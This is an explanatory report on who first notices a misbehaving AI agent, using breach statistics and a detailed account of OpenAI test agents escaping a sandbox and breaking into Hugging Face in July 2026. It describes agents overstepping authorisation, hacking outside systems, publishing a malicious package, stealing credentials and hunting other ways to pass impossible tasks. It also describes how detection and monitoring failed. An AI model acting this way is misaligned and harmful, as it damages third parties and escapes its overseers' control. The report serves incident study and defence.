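# Who is best placed to notice a misbehaving AI agent first

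## What it means to notice a misbehaving agent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, over many steps and with little human direction. People and companies use agents to write software, research a subject or buy things online, and security teams use them to probe networks for weaknesses. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without anyone's authorisation. Some of those organisations had already found the intrusion, but others learned of it only when the AI company wrote to them weeks or months later. The damage an agent can do before someone stops it depends on how soon someone notices and who that is, because each party involved sees a different part of the agent's work.

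### What an agent is and what records it leaves

An agent is a model plus the ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding. The model writes a request for an action (open this page, run this command), and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. This loop can run for hours. The AI company Anthropic says that when its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

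Each pass through the loop adds to a log. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a complete log would contain the standing instructions, the user's request, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning, its actions and answers, and metadata such as timestamps and session identifiers. The stored record of one run is called a transcript, and the reasoning text in it is the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought is often the quickest way to learn why an agent did something, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

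Who holds these records depends on where the agent runs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) compares several arrangements. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code runs commands and changes files on the customer's machine, so the customer has the record of what happened to its files. Every reasoning step goes to Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic has the text that passed through the model. When a software vendor builds an agent into a product, the vendor holds the combined records and its clients get a filtered view of their own activity. If someone downloads a model and runs it entirely on their own hardware, the company that trained it receives no record.

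Network traffic is another trace. An agent that relies on a hosted model must keep contacting that model's servers, and network operators can in principle observe the connections. Bollinger and colleagues add that observers can learn little from traffic volume alone, because so much legitimate software now contacts hosted models too. An agent also leaves the same kinds of traces as a human visitor on the machines it reaches, such as login entries, page requests and altered files.

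A developer that starts investigating an agent's misbehavior two months late may have no transcript to read. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

### Misbehaviour, misuse and malfunction

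An agent misbehaves when it does something that neither the company that trained it nor the person or organisation running it authorised. Misuse is harm that an agent does because the person running it wants that harm. An ordinary malfunction is a failure by the agent or its software at authorised work, such as when it crashes or adds up a column wrongly.

Other writers use different categories. According to a summary by the policy institute IISD, the International AI Safety Report 2026 separates malicious use from malfunctions and counts possible loss of control as a malfunction. *The Shadow Self* (2026) treats misuse, malfunction and misalignment as three kinds of loss of control with different triggers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the evaluation organisation METR, has a narrower scope. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores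 each for how far the agent knowingly overreached and how much it did to hide this. Testing whether an action was authorised has a practical advantage, because nobody needs to establish what the agent knew.

In an invented case, a company asks an agent to free space on a full server and lets it edit and delete files there. The agent deletes the customer database. It had permission to delete files, but the task didn't authorize it to delete the database. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a milder example of the same gap, in which a cooking assistant asked for recipes looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. The agent's goal need not have changed in either case. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), which discusses a deletion very like the invented one, distinguishes an agent that is still trying to free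 space from one that has adopted destruction as its goal. Both count as misbehaviour. If the agent had asked to delete the right file and a faulty storage tool had wiped the wrong disk, that would be a malfunction. The database's own log might look the same either way, with one deletion under a valid account, so an investigator would need the agent's transcript to tell misbehaviour from malfunction.

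In the second case, an agent steals data from a shop on a criminal's orders. This is misuse, because the agent did what the person running it wanted. Something similar happened to Perplexity, an AI search company, in late October and early November 2026. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that hunted for cloud credentials, sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and used more than 40 disposable accounts. Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the activity, and the attack failed. An observer can't tell from such traffic whether a criminal is in charge or an agent has strayed from an innocent job. The clearest sign of a deliberate campaign was an exposed server elsewhere that held the operation's working files and material aimed at two more companies.

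In the third case, someone asks an agent to find the manual for an old dishwasher, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to fetch it. The task was harmless, but nobody authorised the break-in, so this is misbehaviour. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports a similar real incident from August 2026, in which an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

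The second and third cases may look identical to the server's owner, but they differ greatly in who will help. A criminal has every reason to hide what the agent did, whereas the dishwasher's owner, once told, would probably switch it off and hand over the records.

Misbehaviour can be hard to tell apart from a fault in the set-up, even with the transcript. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and it first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. After a longer analysis, it revised that view and found recklessness and reasoning biased towards treating real systems as simulated. If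 the test is authorisation, the acts were misbehaviour under either assessment, because nobody had approved an attack on those organisations.

An agent can also misbehave without harming anyone, for example by getting past a restriction and damaging nothing. Many official definitions of an AI incident would not cover such a case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has actually occurred, while California's law SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls.

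### Developers, deployers, targets and bystanders

Three parties recur in these cases. The developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer is the organisation or person that runs the agent and gives it tasks and permissions. The target is a third party whose systems, data or people the agent affects without permission. The deleted database case has no target, because the agent harmed its deployer rather than a third party.

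One company can be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic was in its hacking exercises. OpenAI held both roles in July 2026, when models under internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts. Such a company has the transcript and knows what it meant to allow, so it lacks only the target's account of what happened. When an outside body does the testing, the developer and deployer are different organizations. Scientific American reported on a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the deployer, and agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet.

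Other people may notice too. A contractor, Irregular, built the environments for Anthropic's exercises, and both firms could have read the logs sooner. In one exercise the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after roughly an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a security company's malware scanner, and the agent had taken that company's credentials. Researchers sometimes work from public traces alone. Fortune (2026) reported that a group called the Nightingale collective had found agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki, and that others then found more affected sites by searching the web. Companies that rent out cloud servers see accounts, bills and traffic.

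Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The figure covers service failures in general, so it is only a loose guide to agents, but it suggests that even the party with the most monitoring tools may miss some problems.

### From detection to notification

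"Noticing" covers four separate tasks. Detection is seeing that something is wrong. Recognition is understanding that the cause is an AI agent acting without authorisation. Attribution is establishing which developer's model, and which run of it, was responsible. Notification is telling someone who can stop the agent or repair the harm.

A party can do one of these without being able to do the next. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified an autonomous agent behind the July intrusion, but eSecurity Planet noted that the company had not yet determined which model drove it. Published reports of AI-assisted hacking show a similar gap. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* had collected 289 such attacks by November 17, 2026, but had a named model for only 119. Most of the attacks involve a human attacker with AI help, and the database covers only attacks that somebody noticed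 and wrote up.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that attribution is hard because neither the affected service nor the developer can link a harmful act to an account alone. The service has evidence of the harmful acts and the network traffic, but neither identifies the account behind the agent. The developer has logs tied to accounts, but no efficient way to find the relevant run among all the others happening at the same time.

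Suppose a travel agency rents a cloud server and runs an agent on it to compare hotel prices. The agent guesses a weak password and enters a hotel's booking system. The hotel detects an unfamiliar login, assumes it was a thief and changes the password. A security firm hired by the hotel reads the logs, finds hundreds of commands issued faster than a person could sustain, and suspects an agent acting on its own. The firm passes the server's address to the cloud company, which knows its customer and telephones the agency. The agency switches the agent off. A week later the developer, given the time of the intrusion, finds the transcript and confirms which model and which run were responsible. The hotel was the first to detect the intrusion, the security firm the first to suspect an agent, the cloud company the first to identify who was running it, and the developer the first to confirm the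 model and run, which happened after the agency had been notified.

Noticing a misbehaving agent first does little good if the party that notices can neither act nor reach someone who can. The hotel could shut the agent out, but the agent could still try another hotel. When PyPI removed the malicious package, it protected later downloaders, but the agent had already taken a security company's credentials. Even a developer that can cut off the model may be too late. OpenAI warns in its customer guide that its monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before an alert appears, and stopping the agent does not undo it. Someone at the deployer still has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. Reaching the target also takes time. Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24, 2026, wrote to the affected organisations on July 27, and was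 still trying to reach one of them on July 30.

The table lists the evidence each party usually has when the agent uses a hosted model. The developer and target rows follow the division that Chocron and colleagues describe.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see | Knows about authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Text going into and out of its model, and the account behind it, for as long as it keeps records | Events on other people's machines, except where they appear in that text | Its own rules and any written instructions; not what the deployer agreed elsewhere |
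| Deployer | The task, the permissions, tool logs and changes on its own systems | Most effects on the target; the inner records of an agent that came inside a vendor's product | What it meant to allow |
| Target | Logins, requests, altered files and traffic on its own systems | The model, the account, the instructions and the reasoning | That it gave no permission; not whether a person ordered the act |
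| Hosts, registries, security firms, researchers | One slice each: server traffic, uploaded packages, malware samples or public posts | Usually the instructions and the reasoning | Little beyond their own terms of use |

The last column matters most for recognition. A target can be certain that an intrusion is wrong but have no way to tell whether the agent belongs to a thief or a travel agency. The deployer could tell immediately if it looked, but it has little reason to look when the agent finishes its task.

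## How often outsiders discover computer intrusions

The known cases of misbehaving agents are few and recent, but security firms have kept statistics on human intruders for well over a decade, including how each victim learned of the break-in. These statistics give a rough idea of how often an organisation spots an intruder itself and how often someone else has to tell it. If outsiders discover many human intruders, that is some reason to expect them to discover many misbehaving agents too. But unlike a human intruder, an agent has a developer who may hold a step-by-step record of the attack.

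### Who discovered the break-ins of 2025

Organisations hire Mandiant, a security firm within Google Cloud, to investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work and covers the targeted attacks the firm investigated in 2025. The sample includes only intrusions that somebody had discovered and that the victim asked Mandiant to investigate.

Victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, for example because a security product raised an alert or an employee reported something odd. An outside body, such as the police or a security company, told the victim in 34% of cases. The attacker did so in the other 14%, usually with a ransom note. A year earlier, victims detected 43% of intrusions themselves, and outside bodies reported another 43%.

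An outside body often sees several victims at once, so it can find an intrusion that one victim missed. In one 2025 campaign that Mandiant describes, a group broke into a software provider, stole the digital tokens that gave access to its clients' systems, and used them to download the clients' code and look for more passwords. A client checking its own logs might have seen only a valid token in use, but an investigator at the provider could work out which clients to warn.

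Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and charge for unlocking them, so they have to make themselves known to collect the money. They announced 44% of ransomware intrusions, while victims detected 41% themselves and outside bodies reported 15%. Attackers announced only 10% of other intrusions, while victims detected 53% and outside bodies reported 37%. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations, so the overall figures are close to those for other intrusions.

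Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days from the start of an intrusion to its detection. The median in 2025 was 14 days. It was 9 days when the victim detected the intrusion and 25 days when someone outside told the victim. One chart divides the outside notices by source, with a median of 26 days for those from outside organizations and 7 days for those from attackers. Although 41.5% of the intrusions were detected within a week, about 38% went on for more than a month and 6% for more than a year. In espionage cases the median was 122 days.

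### The record since 2011

Mandiant's figures on who discovered each intrusion go back to 2011. The table gives selected years, and its "someone else" column includes attackers as well as outside organizations.

| Year | Victim detected it | Someone else told the victim | Median dwell time, all cases | Median, victim detected it | Median, someone else did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6% | 94% | 416 days | – | – |
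| 2015 | 47% | 53% | 146 days | 56 days | 320 days |
| 2017 | 62% | 38% | 101 days | 57.5 days | 186 days |
| 2020 | 59% | 41% | 24 days | 12 days | 73 days |
| 2022 | 37% | 63% | 16 days | 13 days | 19 days |
| 2024 | 43% | 57% | 11 days | 10 days | 11 days |
| 2025 | 52% | 48% | 14 days | 9 days | 25 days |

The share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves rose from 6% in 2011, far below any later year, to 37% in 2012. That jump may be due as much to a change in who hired Mandiant as to better detection. Since 2015 the share has ranged from 37% to 62%, with no clear trend and an average of about 51%.

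Median dwell time fell from 146 days to 14 over the same period. Victims and outsiders both became much faster at noticing intrusions, yet outsiders still alerted the victim in about half the cases, so better alarms have evidently not removed the need for outside warnings.

A single year's figure may mislead, because regional results can change a lot from one year to the next. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, victims detected 41% of intrusions themselves in 2024 and 60% in 2025. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, the share rose from 31% to 49%. Security teams across an entire region are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so part of the increase probably comes from a change in the mix of cases.

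### What Verizon and IBM count

Two other annual reports cover similar topics with different samples. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensics firms and insurance brokers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data, so an intruder who only shut down a server wouldn't qualify.

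Verizon's team also gathers cases in bulk from ransomware gangs' activity and from large extortion campaigns that have become public. This helps to explain why ransomware appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. If Mandiant's caseload had contained as much ransomware as Verizon's, and each type of case had kept its 2025 split of who discovered the intrusion, attackers would have announced about 26% of the intrusions instead of 14%. Outside bodies would have reported about 26% instead of 34%, and victims would have discovered about 47% themselves instead of 52%.

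Attackers' announcements are also poor evidence of a break-in. Ransomware gangs publish lists of victims, and Verizon's team compared these lists with payments into the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, about 9% of the listed victims had paid. The team had expected a higher share and thought the low figure might mean that gangs invent some of the victims they list.

Verizon reports that when a company puts a database on the internet without access controls, security researchers are the most common finders. They then try to warn the owner, if they can identify the owner. Verizon also reports that when someone publishes private records on a public website by mistake, a customer typically discovers them by searching for their own name after search engines have indexed the page. In both cases the company has no intruder to detect, and anyone on the internet can see the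 problem.

IBM's study is much smaller. It rests on interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. This figure and Mandiant's 14 days measure different things. IBM includes the time spent containing a breach after its discovery. It also reports an average, which a few very long cases can raise, while Mandiant reports a median, which such cases barely affect.

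IBM also found that internal security teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers did. Those providers are contractors working for the victim, so the finding does not show how quickly a police force or a researcher would notice a breach.

The reports also differ on the role of AI. IBM (2026) classed one in four malicious breaches as "AI-enabled", mostly cases of deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures, and did not regard it as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. IBM's figure covers criminals' misuse of AI as a tool, so it doesn't measure how often an AI agent broke in without anyone wanting it to.

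### What the figures leave out

These reports include only intrusions that someone discovered. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies and 40 of the break-ins are never discovered. If the victims detect 52% of the other 60, the published share is 52%, although the victims detected only about 31 of the 100 break-ins. The figures show who discovered the known intrusions, but they can't show how likely an intrusion is to be discovered, because nobody knows how many stay hidden.

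Evidence of an intrusion sometimes disappears before anyone looks for it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026, executive edition) describes intrusions that used a hidden back door called Brickstorm and lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time the victims learned of the intruder, many could no longer establish how it had got in. A company whose intruder left after a month might have nothing to find by the time it checked.

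Organisations that hire Mandiant are not typical either, because they can afford outside investigators and have had a break-in serious enough to need them. A company that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to call, which may lower the share of cases in the sample that victims detect themselves. A small hotel or a school may have no one watching its systems and is also unlikely to become a client, which may raise that share. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

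One of Mandiant's cases shows how much detection depends on whether anyone is paying attention. An employee downloaded a program that criminals had tampered with, and the intruders stole a large volume of customer data before deploying ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, another tampered download let in a second group. The security team stopped that intrusion within two hours, which Mandiant attributes to the team's heightened vigilance after the first attack. Even so, the team missed the download itself and reacted to what the second group did once inside.

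The longer dwell times under external discovery would appear even if outsiders reported intrusions quickly. An outsider can be first only if the victim hasn't noticed yet, so outsiders' cases are largely the ones that the victim's alarms missed. For example, a company's alarms might catch an intruder in the first week or not at all, while the police learn of intrusions at a steady rate. Nearly every intrusion the police reported would then be more than a week old, even if they passed on each tip within an hour.

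The gap between the two medians has also varied widely. It was 264 days in 2015 and one day in 2024. In the ransomware cases of 2025, the median was shorter when an outside body told the victim (8 days) than when the victim detected the intrusion itself (12 days). This reversal suggests that outsiders are not inherently slow.

### When the wrongdoer already has a login

A company that runs an agent on its own systems gives it an account, permissions and work to do, so an agent that misbehaves resembles an employee breaking the rules more than an outside intruder. In Verizon's report, privilege misuse, in which people abuse access that their employer gave them, accounts for 766 breaches, just under 4% of the total.

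Where Verizon could establish a motive, it was convenience in 60% of the breaches and money in 33%. In a common example, an employee who wants to work from home emails company data to a personal account. The employee is only trying to get the job done, but has broken the rules on handling data and caused a breach. An AI agent does something very similar when it ignores a restriction that stands in the way of its task.

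Verizon warns that misuse is hard to detect as it happens because the employee is using access that the job requires, so alarms for unauthorized access won't go off. When someone with access to sensitive data resigns or loses their job, Verizon recommends reviewing what they have been doing, a simple check that has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. A deployer could likewise check an agent by reading its transcript when the task ends, and the transcript would usually be far more complete than the traces an employee leaves.

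Without such a check, misconduct by insiders can last a long time. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. The median time to detect one was 122 days, nearly nine times the median for all intrusions, and several went undetected for more than a year. These workers are an extreme case because they conceal who they are. But they use accounts their employer issued, so someone looking for break-ins would find none.

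Outsiders are of limited help in detecting wrongdoing that stays inside an organization. A researcher can come across a database that an employee has left open to the internet, but can't see an employee copying files between internal folders. Similarly, if an AI agent stays within its deployer's systems, only the deployer and the developer are likely to have any evidence of what it did. Outsiders are more likely to notice it once it reaches someone else's server or posts something in public.

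### From human intruders to agents

The argument from breach data can now be set out in full:

1. Outsiders discover a large share of the computer intrusions that come to light.
2. Intrusions by misbehaving agents resemble intrusions by people.
3. Outsiders will therefore discover a large share of the agent intrusions that come to light.

Mandiant's figures are good evidence that outsiders often discover human intruders. In fifteen years, the share of victims who learned of the intrusion from someone else has never fallen below 38%. It is much less certain that AI agents resemble human intruders.

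Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 users whom Anthropic had penalised for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and February 2026. They compared the techniques these users asked the model to help with against a public catalogue of known attacks. The median technique appeared in 55 existing hacking tools or malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly speeding up attacks that defenders already knew how to detect, though it added that this might be out of date by publication. The study also covers only people who wanted to do harm, and an agent that strays from an innocent task may choose different methods.

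Some human attacks have become extremely fast. One criminal group often breaks in and then hands its access to another, and Mandiant found that the median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Yet victims took a median of 9 days to detect the intrusions they found themselves. The longest Claude run in Anthropic's tests lasted about 34 hours, so a target that took 9 days to notice it would be roughly a week too late to interrupt it, although it could still repair the damage and ask who was responsible. Working fast can also expose an agent, as the flood of requests to Perplexity may have done.

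Intruders who try to stay hidden have the longest dwell times. Spies, for example, delete traces, use the victim's own administrative tools and wait for months. An agent that breaks into a server to fetch a dishwasher manual has no need to stay once it has the file. A short visit leaves less to notice, but the agent may also take less care to clean up. Some agents conceal their actions, which is why METR scores concealment in its list of incidents.

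An agent can also escape notice without trying, because automated visitors are now so common. Verizon reports that traffic from AI crawlers, which collect training data, and fetchers, which retrieve pages for a user or an agent, grew by 21% a month between May and December 2025, while human traffic barely grew. A website owner who sees a program requesting page after page therefore has less reason than before to suspect an attack.

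Extortionists want their victims to know about them, but an agent pursuing an ordinary task has no such motive. Mandiant's cases without ransomware are therefore the better comparison, though attackers still announced 10% of those intrusions. Of the rest, victims detected about 59% and outside bodies reported 41%. Some of the announced intrusions might otherwise never have been discovered, so the undiscovered share is probably higher among intruders who keep quiet than among human intruders as a whole.

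After a human breaks into a computer system, investigators usually have to reconstruct the attack from traces left on the victim's machines and network. No third party normally has a running record of each command and the reason for it. When an agent runs on a hosted model, the model's developer receives much of this information during the attack. Anthropic could analyse 793 malicious users without needing reports from victims because the users' requests had passed through its systems.

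This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, because it gives the developer a chance to be first that nobody has with an ordinary human intruder. But the developer still has to find the harmful run among all the others, and it has no record of the run if the model ran on someone else's hardware. The 793 users are only those Anthropic caught, and the count leaves out any it missed, just as breach statistics leave out intrusions that nobody finds.

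The developer may also delete its records before a target reports an intrusion. About 38% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 sample went undiscovered for more than 30 days, which was Anthropic's default retention period that year. If targets noticed agents no faster than they notice people, more than a third of their reports could reach the developer after it had deleted the transcripts. To keep the best evidence of what happened in those cases, the developer would have to find them itself within 30 days.

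"Outsider" also covers the attacker's side, because Mandiant's figures count only the victim's own staff as insiders. The attacker's side knows the most about an intrusion but tells the victim only when it wants money. An AI agent, however, may have an owner who never wanted the attack and would be willing to report it. If the travel agency whose agent got into a hotel's booking system read its logs and called the hotel, that would count as outside discovery, just as a call from the police would. So would a warning from the agent's developer.

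Victims could therefore hear from outsiders in a large share of cases even if developers and deployers noticed every one first. The fact that 34% of victims heard from an outside body doesn't show whether a developer is more likely to notice than a researcher or the police, because no one in the human cases had a role like the developer's.

The 52% who detected the intrusion themselves are a better guide to how often an AI agent's targets will notice it. These targets have much the same logs and alarms as the victims of human intruders, and can spot an unfamiliar login just as well. They will probably detect many agent intrusions unaided, but they would also have to recognise that an agent was responsible, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

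## What the target sees: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face shut them out a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. The case is the strongest evidence so far that a target can notice an intrusion before the developer does, although OpenAI had seen agents of the same kind misbehave weeks earlier.

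### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and the other was a research model for internal use only. The test used ExploitGym, an academic collection of 898 real software vulnerabilities, and each agent had to turn one of them into a working attack. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

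The agents could still reach Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages. From 8 July they exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. Many had been set a task that was probably impossible, because 198 of the 898 problems have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. They looked for other ways to pass, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. They used login credentials they had found online to upload datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose files and run commands. They had administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running a command there.

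The agents copied four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets that seemed to contain material from hacking benchmarks, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it publishes, but had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*.

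### The two companies' timelines

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | – | Agents escape the sandbox unnoticed |
| 11 July | Agents enter its production systems | – |
| 13 July | Staff cut off the agents' access | – |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without knowing whose agents they were | – |
| 17 July | – | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
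| 19 July | – | A monitoring tool flags odd activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches | Makes the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about two and a half days after it began. The alert that set off OpenAI's investigation came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a day later, four days after Hugging Face had described it publicly and 12 days after the escape on 8 July.

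In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims who detected an intrusion themselves took a median of nine days, so Hugging Face was fast. OpenAI's 11 days from the escape to the alert would be normal for a company with a human intruder, but OpenAI had started these agents itself and was recording what they did.

On 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run that day, in which another internal model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to create a new administrator login. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might not have found its link to the Hugging Face attack until Hugging Face's investigators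 traced the attack back to OpenAI.

Reporters had worked out some of these dates before OpenAI published its technical report. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters account in which OpenAI employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the delay in telling Hugging Face at roughly ten days.

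OpenAI's own dates span nine days, from 11 to 20 July. They agree with Reuters on the main point, that OpenAI made the link only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its key findings, but the chronology of what OpenAI's staff knew is still the company's own account.

### When the alarm fired and when someone answered it

The servers and networks of a large platform constantly produce security events, most of them harmless. Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the events that deserve attention. The company detected the intrusion when this system connected several of these events.

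The agents' many failures made that harder. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. It published its findings on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In extracts reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. Defenders had to connect faint signals from several systems while the agents were still trying new routes.

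No one responded to the software's alarm at once. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, concludes from the July timeline that the software connected the signals but failed to rate the alert as critical and page the staff on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* draws on the same timeline but says the signals were never connected during the attack. Hugging Face's first disclosure fits Hatagale's reading better, because it credits the connected signals with revealing the compromise. In it, Hugging Face also promises that a serious alert will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week (11 July was a Saturday).

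Press accounts also disagree about when detection happened. The Wall Street Journal reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Mexico Business News reports that the agents were inside for about three days before detection, which is slightly longer than their whole stay. Both figures make sense if the Journal counted from the software's first alert and Mexico Business News counted until staff understood what was happening. Most likely, then, the software raised an alert on Saturday and staff responded on Sunday or Monday, but the exact hours remain uncertain.

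According to noze, the agents took 3,892 actions on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, together more than a quarter of the campaign's total. On those two days they used credentials they had already stolen to explore the company's internal network and get into its source code. Paging someone on Saturday evening might have prevented much of this.

### An agent, but whose?

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. The company had seen many thousands of actions spread across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with a control channel that kept moving between public web services. The software directing the agents looked like a tool for security research. According to an outside analysis relayed by Mexico Business News, the agents also repeated finished work, issued incoherent commands and often failed to hide what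 they were doing.

Hugging Face also had evidence that most targets would lack. The agents had taken over a poorly secured program that a third party was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this base. It could then compare the commands in those logs with its own records of what its servers had done.

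Even so, Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack. It did not know whether someone had tricked a hosted model into ignoring its restrictions or was running a downloadable model without any. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Its disclosure described an attacker bound by no usage policy. Hugging Face had correctly recognised that the attacker was an agent, but it could not have known that nobody had ordered the attack.

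### Why hosted models refused to read the logs

To analyse the attack logs, which ran to more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face first turned to commercial AI models hosted by their providers. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

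The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. Running it there kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. According to noze, a simple search had found only a quarter of the secrets in the logs, because the agents had scrambled the rest. GLM-5.2 helped work out the scrambling method and recover them.

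Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that defenders under attack need near-frontier models within hours or minutes. He complained that providers were instead pointing defenders towards "a closed-door, vetted application program" (Carrier Management, 2026). But a filter that let through anyone claiming to be a victim would let attackers through too. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious files before an emergency, and to keep a model they can run themselves.

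Hugging Face's own detection system raised the first alarm, and the refusals did not delay it. They did hinder the investigation that followed into what the intruder was and what it had taken. A company without the hardware or staff to run a capable model would have taken longer to find out.

### How credentials and a hostname led to OpenAI

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials while examining files from an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had used the account to store tools and stolen data. The responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

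Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. By that account, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident when it learned that the credentials no longer worked.

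Together, these items were much stronger evidence than any one alone. Two unrelated thieves could have had the same stolen credential, and OpenAI's hostname could have meant that the attacker had broken into OpenAI as well. But OpenAI also knew that its own agents had been using the storage account that Hugging Face had found in the attack.

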